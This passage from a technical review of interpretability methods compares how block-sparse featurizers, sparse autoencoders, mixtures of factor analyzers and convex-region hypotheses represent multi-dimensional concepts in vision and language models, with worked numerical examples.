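The Group Lasso version has no fixed k. It shrinks the norm of every block by that block's threshold and sets the block to zero if its norm doesn't exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 1, a code of (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), which has norm 4 and points the same way, while (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0, 0). The objective is smoother than a hard count, but strong concepts shrink along with weak ones. The number of active blocks is also hard to set in advance. Fel and colleagues switch the penalty on only when that number exceeds a target, and they compare this version with the others at the same average number of active blocks.

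All three versions share a loss term that the table omits. This term trains the strongest unselected blocks to reconstruct what the selected blocks leave over. The idea comes from SAE training, where such a term keeps rarely used atoms from dropping out of the dictionary.

None of the three applies a ReLU, the step in an ordinary SAE that sets negative numbers to zero. A ReLU would confine a two-dimensional block to the quarter of its plane where neither coordinate is negative, and a three-dimensional block to an eighth of its space. On a circle around the origin, only orientations from 0 to 90 degrees would be unchanged. At norm 5, a curve at 127 degrees has coordinates of about (−3, 4), which would become (0, 4), the code for 90 degrees. A curve at 233 degrees, at about (−3, −4), would become (0, 0). The choice of axes would also determine which quarter is kept, though it should not matter.

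In their blog post, Fel and colleagues say that removing the ReLU matters for all of their variants. In their published test on another method, SMixAE, they removed the rectifier and changed the selection rule at the same time. Recovery of synthetic manifolds rose from 0.71 to 0.85, but the gain can't be attributed to removing the rectifier alone.

The baseline SAE is the Vanilla version with b = 1, so it also keeps signs. One of its atoms can represent both a direction and its opposite, which would take two atoms in an SAE with a ReLU.

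### One activation, worked through

One example is a Grassmannian featurizer with three two-dimensional blocks, k = 1, γ = 1 and activations of length d = 4. The blocks have six directions in total in a four-dimensional space, so they are in superposition. Blocks A and B are perpendicular, and block C overlaps with both. The encoder multiplies the activation x = (3, 4, 1, 0) by each direction.

| Block | Directions | Code | Norm | Squared error if only this block is active |
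|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 25 |
| C | (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71) | (2.83, 2.83) | 4 | 10 |

Block A has the largest norm, so the featurizer keeps A's code and sets the codes of the other two blocks to zero. The decoder returns 3·(1, 0, 0, 0) + 4·(0, 1, 0, 0) = (3, 4, 0, 0). If A holds the circle of orientations, the code represents a curve with strength 5 at an angle of 53 degrees.

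An SAE with the same six directions as separate atoms and k = 1 would keep only the second direction of A, at strength 4. Its squared error would be 10, and it would lose the angle. At k = 2 it would match the block's reconstruction, but it would list two atoms as if they were two concepts.

Choosing the block by its norm gives the exact answer here. Each block's directions are perpendicular and have length one, so the squared error is ‖x‖² minus the chosen block's squared norm, or 26 − 25 = 1 for A. When k = 1, the block with the largest norm therefore always gives the smallest error. Minimizing the original objective also activates only A for any λ between 0.5 and 12.5, since activating A lowers half the squared error by 12.5 and adding B lowers it by only another 0.5.

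With k = 2, the shortcut fails to select the best pair, A and B, which reconstruct x perfectly. C has a larger norm than B, so the featurizer selects A and C and double-counts the part they share. The reconstruction is (5, 6, 2, 2), with a squared error of 13. Lowering the scale γ to 0.59 reduces the error to 1.6, which is still worse than using A alone. This example exaggerates the problem, because random small subspaces overlap much less in 768 dimensions than in four, and training can move them further apart. But it shows that deriving the ideal objective is not enough to justify a featurizer that only approximates it.

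### Finding a curve inside a flat block

Each block is a flat subspace. The theory starts by describing an activation as a sum of points on manifolds, which can be curved, but then replaces each manifold with a subspace and so loses the curvature. The prior's slab is uniform over the ball, so the objective is the same whether a concept's points fill a disc or lie only on its rim. Any curvature has to be found after training, by looking at where a block's contributions lie.

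The selection rule complicates this check. In the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions, a block is active only if its norm is among the k largest, so contributions close to zero never appear. As a result, even a concept that fills a disc evenly would have a hole in the middle of its plot. Better evidence for a curve would be a ring much thinner than its radius, or points that follow a bent path away from the origin.

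A block can also hold more than one concept. If two unrelated directions are nearly always active together, putting them in the same block means selecting one block instead of two, and the objective doesn't prevent this. A natural check is to apply the test by Engels and colleagues from the previous section to each block, to see whether some rotation makes its coordinates independent. Conversely, a concept that spans more than b dimensions has to spread over several blocks, because every block in the dictionary has the same dimension b.

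### A sum of regions or a choice among regions

Researchers had treated concepts as regions with several dimensions before block-sparse featurizers, but mostly by sorting each activation into a single region. Block-sparse featurizers instead represent an activation as a sum of blocks, which can require a much smaller dictionary. If a model has 100 concepts and any three can occur together, a sum needs 100 blocks, while sorting needs a region for each of the 161,700 combinations of three.

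Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, defined a concept as a subspace whose dimension can vary between concepts. To find the subspaces, they tried to express the activation at each image position as a combination of as few other activations as possible. Activations from the same subspace should appear in each other's combinations, so the researchers used these combinations to sort the activations into clusters. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions of each cluster and a standard heuristic to choose how many to keep. They needed far fewer of these concepts than single directions to account for a given share of a classifier's output.

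This way of clustering assumes that every activation belongs to one subspace. The activation of a curve in shadow belongs to the sum of two, so the best combination may include activations of plain curves and of shadows of other objects, which blurs the clusters. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that, when activations are additive mixtures, one should group the dictionary's directions rather than the activations, since an activation has no single label.

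MCD assigns each activation to a single subspace, as Fel and colleagues describe, only during the discovery step. Once the subspaces are fixed, it splits every new activation into a sum of contributions from all of them plus a remainder. Because the classifier's final layer is linear, each contribution adds a definite amount to a class's score, and the amounts add up to the whole score apart from a constant. However, the sum isn't sparse, and the split is unique only if the subspaces' dimensions total no more than d. MCD therefore can't accommodate superposition. With d = 768, it could represent at most 256 three-dimensional concepts.

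In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) introduced a nonlinear successor that drops the requirement that concepts be flat. They defined a concept in a vision transformer as a manifold of any shape, represented by a cloud of activations. They compressed activations of length 768 to at most 50 dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and then looked for dense clusters with an algorithm that can leave stray points unassigned. Each activation receives a score for each cluster, which they interpret as the probability that it belongs there. An activation that scores 0.5 for "curve" and 0.5 for "shadow" could therefore be an uncertain case of either, and the scores do not divide it into a curve part and a shadow part.

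That drawback matters less for their purpose, which was to compare models rather than list everything a model represents. They applied the method to four transformers with the same architecture but different training, and found that more supervision went with less structure in the activations. Unlike block-sparse featurizers, the method can follow a curved shape directly.

The distinction between choosing and summing is clearest in a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s that *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies to language models. The mixture divides activation space into regions, each with a centre μ, a few directions of variation W, and a weight for how common it is. To generate an activation, the model picks one region c, moves a random distance from its centre along each of its directions, and adds noise: x = μ_c + W_c z + ε. Because each region has its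 own centre, it can lie anywhere in the space, whereas a block must pass through the origin.

Apart from the centres, this is the block model with exactly one active block. The mixture reconstructs an activation by averaging the estimates from all regions, with weights that add up to one. If x is again (3, 4, 1, 0) and the only two regions are the planes of blocks A and B, both centred on zero, the estimates are roughly (3, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Averaging them with weight w on the first gives (3w, 4w, 1 − w, 0), which doesn't equal x for any value of w, although adding the two estimates does give x. The weights represent uncertainty about which region produced the activation, so they can't indicate that both are present.

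A weighted average of points from separate unbounded subspaces can equal their sum, since ½·(2m₁) + ½·(2m₂) = m₁ + m₂, although Fel and colleagues make the stronger claim that no such average can. Averaging falls short because each region contributes its own best estimate of x, not a point twice as far out. Consistent with this, adding the contributions of the learned regions instead of averaging them raised recovery from 0.38 to 0.88 on synthetic activations constructed as sums. The regions had captured useful subspaces, and averaging caused most of the shortfall. But a test on data built from sums favours a method that adds, so it cannot settle whether activations in real vision models are sums.

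Bhalla and colleagues prove a related limit for dictionaries whose entries are points, or landmarks. Suppose that the curve and shadow contributions lie in perpendicular subspaces, that both are always present, and that the shadow contribution has length at least 0.5. If every landmark lies within 0.1 of an actual activation, then every landmark is at least 0.4 away from the curve manifold. The landmarks can therefore trace the doughnut accurately without any of them lying near the circle. This result depends on the two concepts always occurring together. If curves sometimes appeared without shadow, landmarks could lie on the circle itself.

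### Roots in statistics and the visual cortex

Block sparsity is much older than its use in interpretability. Yuan and Lin introduced the group lasso in 2006 for regression problems where several variables belong together, such as the columns that encode the categories of one survey question. It penalises the sum of the groups' norms. This penalty can remove whole groups because a norm, unlike its square, has a sharp corner at zero. The Group Lasso featurizer applies the same penalty to blocks of directions.

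The other source of this view is models of vision. A simple cell in the primary visual cortex responds to an edge or stripe with a certain orientation at a certain position. A complex cell also responds to a certain orientation, but its response changes little when the position shifts. Adelson and Bergen's 1985 energy model explains how a cell could do this. The model uses two filters with the same orientation whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle. For a striped pattern with contrast r and position φ, their outputs are r cos φ and r sin φ. The sum of their squares is r², which does not depend on position.

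That sum is the squared norm of a two-dimensional block. In 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer used their method, independent subspace analysis, to learn such groups of filters from photographs instead of designing them by hand. The pooled output of each group showed the same tolerance to position as a complex cell. Hyvärinen and Hoyer fixed the group size in advance, as Fel and colleagues do with b.

The analogy supports grouping directions, but complex cells discard the coordinate φ that a block-sparse featurizer keeps. Fel and colleagues cite hyperacuity as evidence that the brain uses such coordinates somewhere. People can detect smaller misalignments between two lines than the spacing of the detectors in the eye would suggest, which requires comparing graded responses across many cells. Only experiments on a vision model can show whether its later layers also use the position inside a block.

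## The view that a concept is a convex region between prototypes

Block-sparse featurizers do not specify what shape a concept has inside its subspace. The last part of *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel et al., ICLR 2026) suggests that each concept in DINOv2 fills a region whose corners are a few prototype activations, and that an activation is a sum of points from a few such regions. The paper calls this the Minkowski representation hypothesis. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it, as it does in a disc but not in a ring.

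The idea comes from cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, which describes how people represent concepts. As Fel and colleagues summarise it, objects are points in spaces whose dimensions are qualities such as colour, weight or temperature, and a concept is a convex region in one of these spaces. If two shades count as red, so does every shade on the straight line between them. Each region has prototypes, and an object near a prototype is a clearer example of the concept than one far away.

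### The definition

The hypothesis uses a large dictionary of archetypes, which are fixed points in activation space, and divides them into m groups called tiles. A tile with archetypes a₁ to a_q contributes

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_q a_q, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

A tile can contribute any point in a polytope, a flat-sided convex region with archetypes as its corners. An activation is the sum of the points contributed by a few active tiles. For a patch that shows a rabbit, one tile might contribute a point near "rabbit" in a region of animals, another a point in a region of image positions, and a third a point in a region of depths.

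This is the additive mixture of manifolds in which each manifold is a polytope. An SAE also adds up vectors scaled by strengths, but those strengths have no upper limit, whereas a tile's contribution always stays inside its polytope.

The definition also requires the set of all activations to equal the Minkowski sum of all m polytopes. That doesn't quite fit with having only a few active tiles, because a Minkowski sum takes a point from every polytope. Fel and colleagues also describe the activations as a union of Minkowski sums, one for each selection of tiles, which fits better. The two versions lead to different predictions, since a Minkowski sum of convex regions is convex and a union of such sums usually isn't.

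### The argument from attention

Vision transformers pass information between patches through attention heads. A head computes a query, a key and a value for each patch. To update one patch, it compares that patch's query with all the keys and turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the values, so it always lies in the convex region between them (their convex hull). Multiplying the output by a matrix moves the corners of this region but doesn't change the weights. The layer then adds up its heads' outputs, so the result is a sum of one point from each head's region.

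Suppose that there are two heads with three prototypes each, in a space of two dimensions.

| Head | Prototypes | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | rabbit (5, 1), fox (1, 5), cat (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | (3, 2) |
| Colour | brown (2, 2), white (2, 0), black (0, 2) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (2, 1) |

The activation is (3, 2) + (2, 1) = (5, 3). Across all choices of weights, each head's outputs fill a triangle, and the sums of the two heads' outputs fill a hexagon with corners at (3, 1), (7, 1), (7, 3), (3, 7), (1, 7) and (1, 3).

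The mathematics is correct, but it is far from establishing the hypothesis. The hypothesis requires archetypes that stay fixed across images, but a head's values change with every image. Every head contributes to every patch, so attention alone does not make only a few tiles active. The layer also adds the sum of the heads' outputs to the incoming activation, then applies a further computation that isn't an average.

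Fel and colleagues prove that the outputs fill the whole Minkowski sum if each head can produce any set of weights. DINOv2's heads cannot do this. In the ViT-B version, a query has only 64 numbers to set the weights on a head's 261 values. For DINOv2, the proof therefore shows only that the outputs lie inside the sum.

Another reason they give for expecting prototypes is that DINOv2's training scores the model's outputs against 128,000 learned prototypes for whole images and another 128,000 for hidden patches. However, a small extra network transforms the activations before they are scored, so the training prototypes are not themselves points in activation space.

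### What the DINOv2 dictionary showed

Most of the observations behind the hypothesis come from the dictionary of 32,000 SAE atoms. Fel and colleagues trained it on activations from the final layer of DINOv2's ViT-B, using 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Each photograph yields 261 activations of length 768: one for each of 256 patches, four for the registers and one for a summary vector called the class token. The SAE reconstructed each activation from eight atoms and explained more than 88 percent of the variance.

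The researchers measured how much a task depends on each atom by multiplying the atom's average strength by its overlap with the weights of a linear probe for that task. Classification used the largest share of the dictionary, followed by segmentation and then depth estimation. They think this is probably because the classifier has more independent outputs, so the ordering may reflect the tasks more than DINOv2.

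The top 50 atoms for segmentation were all outline atoms. For depth, the researchers altered images in five ways, such as blurring or warping them, and grouped the atoms by which alterations affected them. They also tested the classification atoms that are active everywhere except on the object, by hiding random parts of images thousands of times. These atoms depended mainly on the object itself, so a heatmap of where an atom is active can mislead readers about what it responds to.

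Several properties of the dictionary and the activations don't fit a set of rarely active, nearly perpendicular directions, but a sum of directions could produce all of these properties.

| Observation | How a sum of directions could produce it |
|---|---|
| Three atoms, for the left, right and bottom of the image, are active across the whole dataset | A few common directions exist alongside many rare ones |
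| Some pairs of atoms are nearly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts | One direction has positive and negative strengths, which this SAE has to split between two atoms |
| Atoms overlap more than random vectors and concentrate in fewer dimensions | Activations vary more in some dimensions, so training places more atoms there |
| The 100 most important atoms for a task overlap more than random atoms | The importance score favours atoms that point towards the same probe weights |
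| In the last layers, a patch's position occupies a plane | There is one direction for horizontal position and one for vertical |
| Patches from one image form a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, even without their position | An image contains few concepts, and their strengths change gradually between neighbouring patches |

Fel and colleagues suggest this explanation for the overlapping atoms. The rule that every atom must be an average of real activations may add to the overlap, since the random vectors they compare against don't follow it. The table is evidence against the strictest form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which no two directions overlap much. Fel and colleagues describe their own hypothesis as a refinement of the linear one and don't claim to have contradicted it.

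### Three direct tests

Fel and colleagues also tested the new hypothesis more directly, on activations from ImageNet's validation images. In one test, they moved in a straight line from one activation to another and measured the distance to the nearest real activation along the way. The line soon moved away from the real activations, while a path made of short steps between neighbouring activations stayed close to them. The researchers count this as support for a Minkowski sum.

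This is hard to accept because a Minkowski sum of convex regions contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the literal definition predicts that the line stays inside. The union version allows the line to leave, but the rival views allow this too. Under the linear representation hypothesis, if two activations each have eight active directions, with none in common, their midpoint has 16 active directions at half strength and may not resemble any real activation. The stepped path stays near the data because its stops are real activations.

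Another test used archetypal analysis, a method from 1994 that reconstructs each data point as a weighted average of a few archetypes, which must themselves be averages of data points. With about ten archetypes per image, it reconstructed the activations with lower error than the SAE did. The method is tightly constrained, but it had the advantage of using new archetypes for each image, while the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images.

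Principal component analysis would be a more informative comparison. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions around their centre, and nine principal components always reconstruct the same activations at least as well. The low error therefore shows that the activations from one image are close to a low-dimensional flat space, but not that they have corners.

Finally, the archetypes formed groups that tended to be active together, as tiles would. But the groups appeared after the researchers sorted the archetypes with a clustering algorithm, which tends to make any grouping look clearer. They found no such groups among the SAE atoms. They call all this evidence preliminary and note that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

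### Measurements of convexity

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Lenka Tětková and colleagues tested Gärdenfors' idea on a wider range of models and found convex regions in models for many kinds of data. According to *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), an account from the researchers' university, self-supervised training produces convex regions, and models with more convex regions learn a specialist task better afterwards.

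The graph convexity score uses paths through the data instead of straight lines. A researcher links each activation to its nearest neighbours, finds the shortest path between two activations of the same category, and calculates what share of the points along it belong to that category. The score is the average share over all such pairs.

*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) applied the score to three families of vision transformers (ViT, BEiT and data2vec), using 27 broad object categories with 100 images each and ten neighbours per activation. In the last layer, scores ranged from 20 percent for the large BEiT to 59 percent for the large ViT. With shuffled labels, about 4 percent of the points between the ends of a path would belong to the right category. After further training to classify ImageNet,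 all six models scored between 65 and 73 percent.

Such training favours convexity because a linear classifier assigns an activation to the class with the highest score, and the region where one class scores highest is always convex. The broad categories in this experiment combine many classes, so the classifier doesn't guarantee that they will have high convexity scores, but it makes high convexity scores less surprising.

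More convex categories were not reliably more human-like. Dorszewski and colleagues compared the models with people's choices of the odd one out among three images. The further training raised convexity by 27 percentage points on average, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points and fell for three of the six models.

The score is also weak evidence for polytopes in particular. It measures whole activations of a category, so it can't show that one component of an activation fills a convex region. Because its paths follow the data, a curved region can also get a perfect score. If activations lie on a ring and a category occupies a quarter of it, the shortest path between two members runs along the ring and stays within the category, even though a straight line between them would pass through the empty space inside the ring.

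### Corners or curves

The circle of curve orientations shows how this view differs from the one behind block-sparse featurizers. The smallest convex region that contains a circle is the whole disc. A tile could represent orientation with eight archetypes spaced around the circle, but the octagon they form includes the centre, where orientation is undefined. The hypothesis would need an extra rule that only neighbouring archetypes mix. A block can represent the circle without such a rule, though it doesn't explain why the centre is empty.

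A block's code can shrink towards zero as a concept fades, but the weights of an active tile always add up to 1. So a tile can represent a faint concept only if its region extends towards the origin, for example by having an archetype there.

A single featurizer could help decide between the two views. A block with b = 3 can represent a tile with three archetypes, since they span at most three dimensions. If the convex view is right, the block's contributions should fill a triangle with recognisable prototypes at the corners, rather than form a bent path or surface.

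### Reading and recovering the regions

Fel and colleagues argue that if their hypothesis holds, a probe should measure how close an activation is to an archetype, because a reading along a fixed direction has no natural end point. In the example, moving right from (5, 3) reaches the edge of the hexagon at (7, 3), and points beyond it are not valid activations. They suggest this could explain why pushing activations too far along a concept direction stops helping or backfires.

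Linear probes would still work in many cases if concepts were convex regions. The weight on "rabbit" in the animal head's output is (first coordinate − 1) / 4, which is 1 at the rabbit prototype and 0 at the other two, so a linear probe with a constant term can compute it exactly. A probe can do the same for any tile whose archetypes span as many dimensions as their number allows, provided that the other active tiles don't interfere. The success of linear probes is therefore not evidence against convex regions.

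Finding the regions is a more serious problem. Even a researcher who knew both triangles in the example could not interpret the activation (5, 3) with certainty, because it is also the sum of pure rabbit (5, 1) and pure black (0, 2). If colour had two dimensions of its own, the activation would be (3, 2, 2, 1), and only one set of weights would fit.

The same hexagon is also the sum of a smaller triangle and three line segments, so a researcher who knew only the hexagon could equally attribute the data to one concept with three prototypes plus three concepts that each vary along a single direction. Fel and colleagues prove that, in general, the set of possible activations at one layer does not determine which regions produced it.

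Their result assumes that the researcher knows only which activations are possible. Real data also show how often each combination occurs. If some patches had no active colour tile, their activations would reveal the animal triangle by itself. Sparse methods depend on this kind of information, although it helps less when two concepts nearly always occur together. Fel and colleagues recommend also using attention weights and activations from earlier layers, since these record the separate contributions before the model adds them up.

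## Whether single directions already cover the manifold in pieces

A defender of single directions can accept that curve orientation forms a circle and still see no need for new tools, because an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve the circle in its code. The dispute is over whether a few atoms represent the whole circle or many atoms each represent a piece, which a researcher then has to fit together.

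Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements of atoms. In capture, one fixed group of atoms, no larger than the manifold's ambient dimension, reconstructs every point on the manifold. Two atoms along the axes u₁ and u₂ would capture the circle of orientations. In shattering, each atom is active on its own stretch of the manifold, and the stretches hardly overlap. For example, 24 atoms could be spaced 15 degrees apart, with only the one nearest to the current angle active. In dilution, several atoms are active at every point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. If each of the 24 atoms were active over a third of the circle, eight would be active at any angle. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

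Reconstruction error differs little between these cases. With 24 atoms and only the nearest one active, the squared error on a circle of radius 1 is at most 0.017. But a researcher who inspects one atom sees "curves near 45 degrees" and nothing that connects it to the other 23. The atoms' exact positions are also arbitrary, since turning all 24 by 5 degrees gives an equally good dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason SAEs trained twice on the same data can learn different atoms.

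### When two atoms are enough for a circle

Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary that reconstructs a manifold well also captures it. The coherence of the dictionary, μ, is the largest overlap |Dᵢ · Dⱼ| between any two atoms. Suppose that a manifold spans m dimensions, that m of the atoms span the same subspace, and that μ < 1/(2m − 1). If the dictionary then reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ, those m atoms alone reconstruct it with an error of at most a constant times λ.

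For a circle, m = 2 and the limit on μ is 1/3. Below this limit, the strongest reading always comes from one of the right atoms. Write a point on the circle as c₁D₁ + c₂D₂, where |c₁| is at least as large as |c₂|. The reading along D₁ is at least |c₁| − μ|c₂| in size, which is at least (1 − μ)|c₁|. The reading along any atom outside the pair is at most μ|c₁| + μ|c₂|, which is at most 2μ|c₁|. So D₁ always gives a stronger reading than any atom outside the pair if 1 − μ > 2μ, or μ < 1/3. With m atoms, the same reasoning gives 1 − (m − 1)μ > mμ, or μ < 1/(2m − 1).

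This condition is sufficient for capture but not necessary, and it is strict. An overlap below 1/3 means that any two atoms, treated as lines, are more than 70 degrees apart. Among any three lines through one point in a plane, two are at most 60 degrees apart, so the plane of the circle can contain at most two atoms. The theorem therefore applies only to dictionaries that don't tile the circle.

It also deals with only one manifold at a time. An activation that is a sum of four circles involves eight atoms, so the same reasoning requires μ < 1/15, or 0.067. But Bhalla and colleagues use 512 directions in 128 dimensions in their experiment, and any set of that size includes a pair with an overlap of at least 0.077.

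The theorem's proof also assumes a different encoder from a trained SAE's. The assumed encoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the atom that best matches the part of the input not yet reconstructed, then refits all the strengths. An SAE picks its atoms in a single pass and may pick different ones. An SAE with a ReLU also can't use negative strengths, so it needs at least three atoms to cover a circle around the origin, one more than the definition of capture allows.

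### What training produces on known manifolds

To find out which arrangement SAEs learn, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from manifolds they chose. They used eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments) in six variants each, and placed each of the 48 manifolds in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of points from four manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these activations and varied the number of active atoms, k, from 3 to 25.

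Their score follows the definition of capture. For each manifold, they selected as many atoms as it has ambient dimensions, choosing those that explained most of its variance. They then set all other atoms to zero and computed R² between the remaining reconstruction and the manifold's true contribution.

The score peaked near k = 4 and fell on both sides. Bhalla and colleagues describe the SAEs as moving from shattering to capture to dilution as k increases. At high k, many redundant atoms were active at each point and individual atoms became less specific.

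The trend is informative, but the labels describe it only loosely. At low k, atoms were used for several unrelated manifolds, whereas in shattering, as defined, each atom covers its own patch of one manifold. The position of the peak is also odd. The manifolds average 2.6 dimensions, so capturing four at once should take about ten active atoms, but an SAE with k = 4 has only one per manifold. The 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available, so the manifolds were not in superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' definition, although random subspaces do overlap somewhat.

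### Why atoms pile up on one manifold

A circle spans only two dimensions, but training can place dozens of atoms on it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a single circle of radius 1, using the usual penalty on the sum of the atoms' strengths. The loss kept falling slightly as they added atoms and levelled off only after dozens.

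Four atoms at right angles already allow perfect reconstruction, so every additional atom serves only to reduce the penalty on the sum of the strengths. With four atoms, exactly reconstructing a point halfway between two of them requires strengths that add up to 1.41, while an atom pointing straight at the point would need a strength of 1. The worst case falls to 1.08 with eight atoms and 1.01 with 24.

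Michaud and colleagues worry that covering a manifold with many atoms could leave too few for rare concepts, because an SAE has a limited number of atoms. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n atoms falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, common manifolds take up a growing share of the atoms as the SAE gets larger. They simulated a case in which only the most common concept was a manifold and every other concept needed one atom. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million atoms found 3 million concepts.

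However, the effect disappeared when the points also varied in their distance from the origin. With distances between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this arguably their most important observation, because concepts in real networks vary in strength.

A likely reason is that an atom's encoder applies a cutoff to a linear reading. On a circle of radius 1, a cutoff of 0.94 makes an atom respond only within 20 degrees of its direction. At radius 2, the same cutoff lets it respond up to 62 degrees away, and at radius 0.5 it never responds. No fixed cutoff can limit an atom to a narrow range of angles at every strength.

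Every circle in the synthetic benchmarks has a fixed radius, so those tests may exaggerate how much SAEs tile concepts that vary in strength. The comparison with Michaud and colleagues' work isn't exact, because they used sparsity penalties, while the benchmarks use SAEs with a fixed number of active atoms.

In an SAE with 7,680 atoms trained on stage 3b of the vision model InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of the atoms pointed in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. Atoms that finely tile a manifold would produce this pattern, but so would duplicate atoms, which the sparsity penalty does little to prevent.

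### Pieces and curve as two descriptions of one object

Tiling may still describe a manifold well. The best case for this view comes from a language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break.

The researchers found ten dictionary features for this count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. For most counts, two features are active. They also averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed one twisting curve, with 95 percent of its variance in six dimensions. Rebuilding the activations from only the ten features gave nearly the same curve, with mild kinks near the features' directions. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part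 of an activation with the average for another count, the model changed where it broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. A count can be described either by which features are active and how strongly, or by a position along the curve. They also found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, so they did not see the ever finer tiling that Michaud and colleagues feared.

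The next step of the computation is simpler to describe with curves than with features. To detect the end of a line, the model compares the current count with the line width. Some of its attention heads do this by rotating one curve until it lines up with the other at a certain offset, but describing the same step with features takes a long list of interactions between pairs. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax".

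The researchers still needed the features to make the discovery. They had first tried without them and made no progress, partly because they were looking for single directions and for the wrong quantities. They could draw the curve only after they knew which number to average over. A character count is easy to compute for any text, but nobody has a similar list of values for a concept such as "lighting".

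Other language-model results are less clear-cut. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and scored them on known manifolds, such as days, years and colours. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of atoms had passed the ambient dimension, a pattern they classify as dilution. On the manifold of years, some atoms responded to the final digit and others to the decade. Individual atoms matched poorly between SAEs, but the geometry the atoms together gave each manifold matched well.

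### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE has split a manifold into pieces, a researcher needs to find out which atoms belong together. Grouping atoms that point in similar directions can fail whether the atoms capture the manifold or tile it. Two atoms that capture a circle may be perpendicular, as unrelated atoms usually are. If 24 atoms tile a circle evenly, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97, but atoms a quarter turn apart have a cosine of 0 and opposite atoms have −1. A method that links each atom to its neighbours can still group all 24, and Engels and colleagues found their circle of weekdays by grouping similar directions. Linking doesn't work for a coarser tiling, because neighbouring atoms are too dissimilar.

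Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of which atoms are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if atom i is active and to −1 if it isn't, then fit an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of atoms and the second over single atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. Given the state of all the other atoms, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if atoms i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Conditioning on the other atoms removes indirect links, so if A and B each tend to be active with C but are otherwise unrelated, they will be correlated but their coupling will be zero.

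Each arrangement should produce a different pattern of couplings. Atoms that capture a manifold are active together, so their couplings are positive, while those that shatter it have negative couplings because they are active on different inputs. Dilution produces a mixture of the two. Bhalla and colleagues therefore ignore the signs and look for groups of strongly coupled atoms, then check whether the codes of each group vary in only a few dimensions.

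On the 48 synthetic manifolds, the groups were clearest with 8 to 16 active atoms, and decoding each group recovered the shape of its manifold. On Llama, the researchers compared several measures on nine atoms, three from each of three known manifolds. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, how often one atom is active when another is, separated the manifolds most cleanly. Similarity of direction did not separate them. The test was small, and the researchers chose the nine atoms with the help of labels.

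The method has weaknesses that do not show up in the synthetic data. The mathematical result behind it requires every pattern of active and inactive atoms to be possible. An SAE that always activates exactly k atoms violates this requirement, and the fixed number makes atoms appear to exclude each other. Two different concepts that often occur together also produce real couplings between their atoms. The number of couplings is another obstacle, rising from about 131,000 for 512 atoms to 537 million for 32,768 atoms. Bhalla and colleagues themselves describe post-hoc grouping as a workaround. Jerpelea tried Ising-style analysis and other grouping methods on SAEs trained on vision models, with little success.

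### A direct comparison on 128 known factors

A block-sparse featurizer should make such grouping unnecessary. Fel and colleagues tested this on a harder benchmark with 128 factors in 128 dimensions. Half are line segments, which suit an SAE, and half are curved manifolds or disks. The factors' subspaces have roughly 240 dimensions in total, so the factors are in superposition. Each activation is a noiseless sum of four factors.

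For each factor, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence and measured how much of the factor's true contribution that block alone reconstructed. An SAE has no blocks, so they used as many of its best-fitting atoms as the factor has ambient dimensions. They also tested SMixAE, an autoencoder with small multi-dimensional units, and the mixture of factor analyzers, each in its original and repaired forms.

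| Featurizer | Mean recovery R² | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers (three versions) | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| SAE with a fixed number of active atoms | about 0.53 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Least squares, given the true active subspaces | 0.99 | – |

The last row is a practical upper limit. The repaired mixture comes fairly close to it but needs more computation than a block-sparse featurizer, which takes a single pass. For each activation, the mixture selects the best-fitting subspaces and then solves for all their coordinates together.

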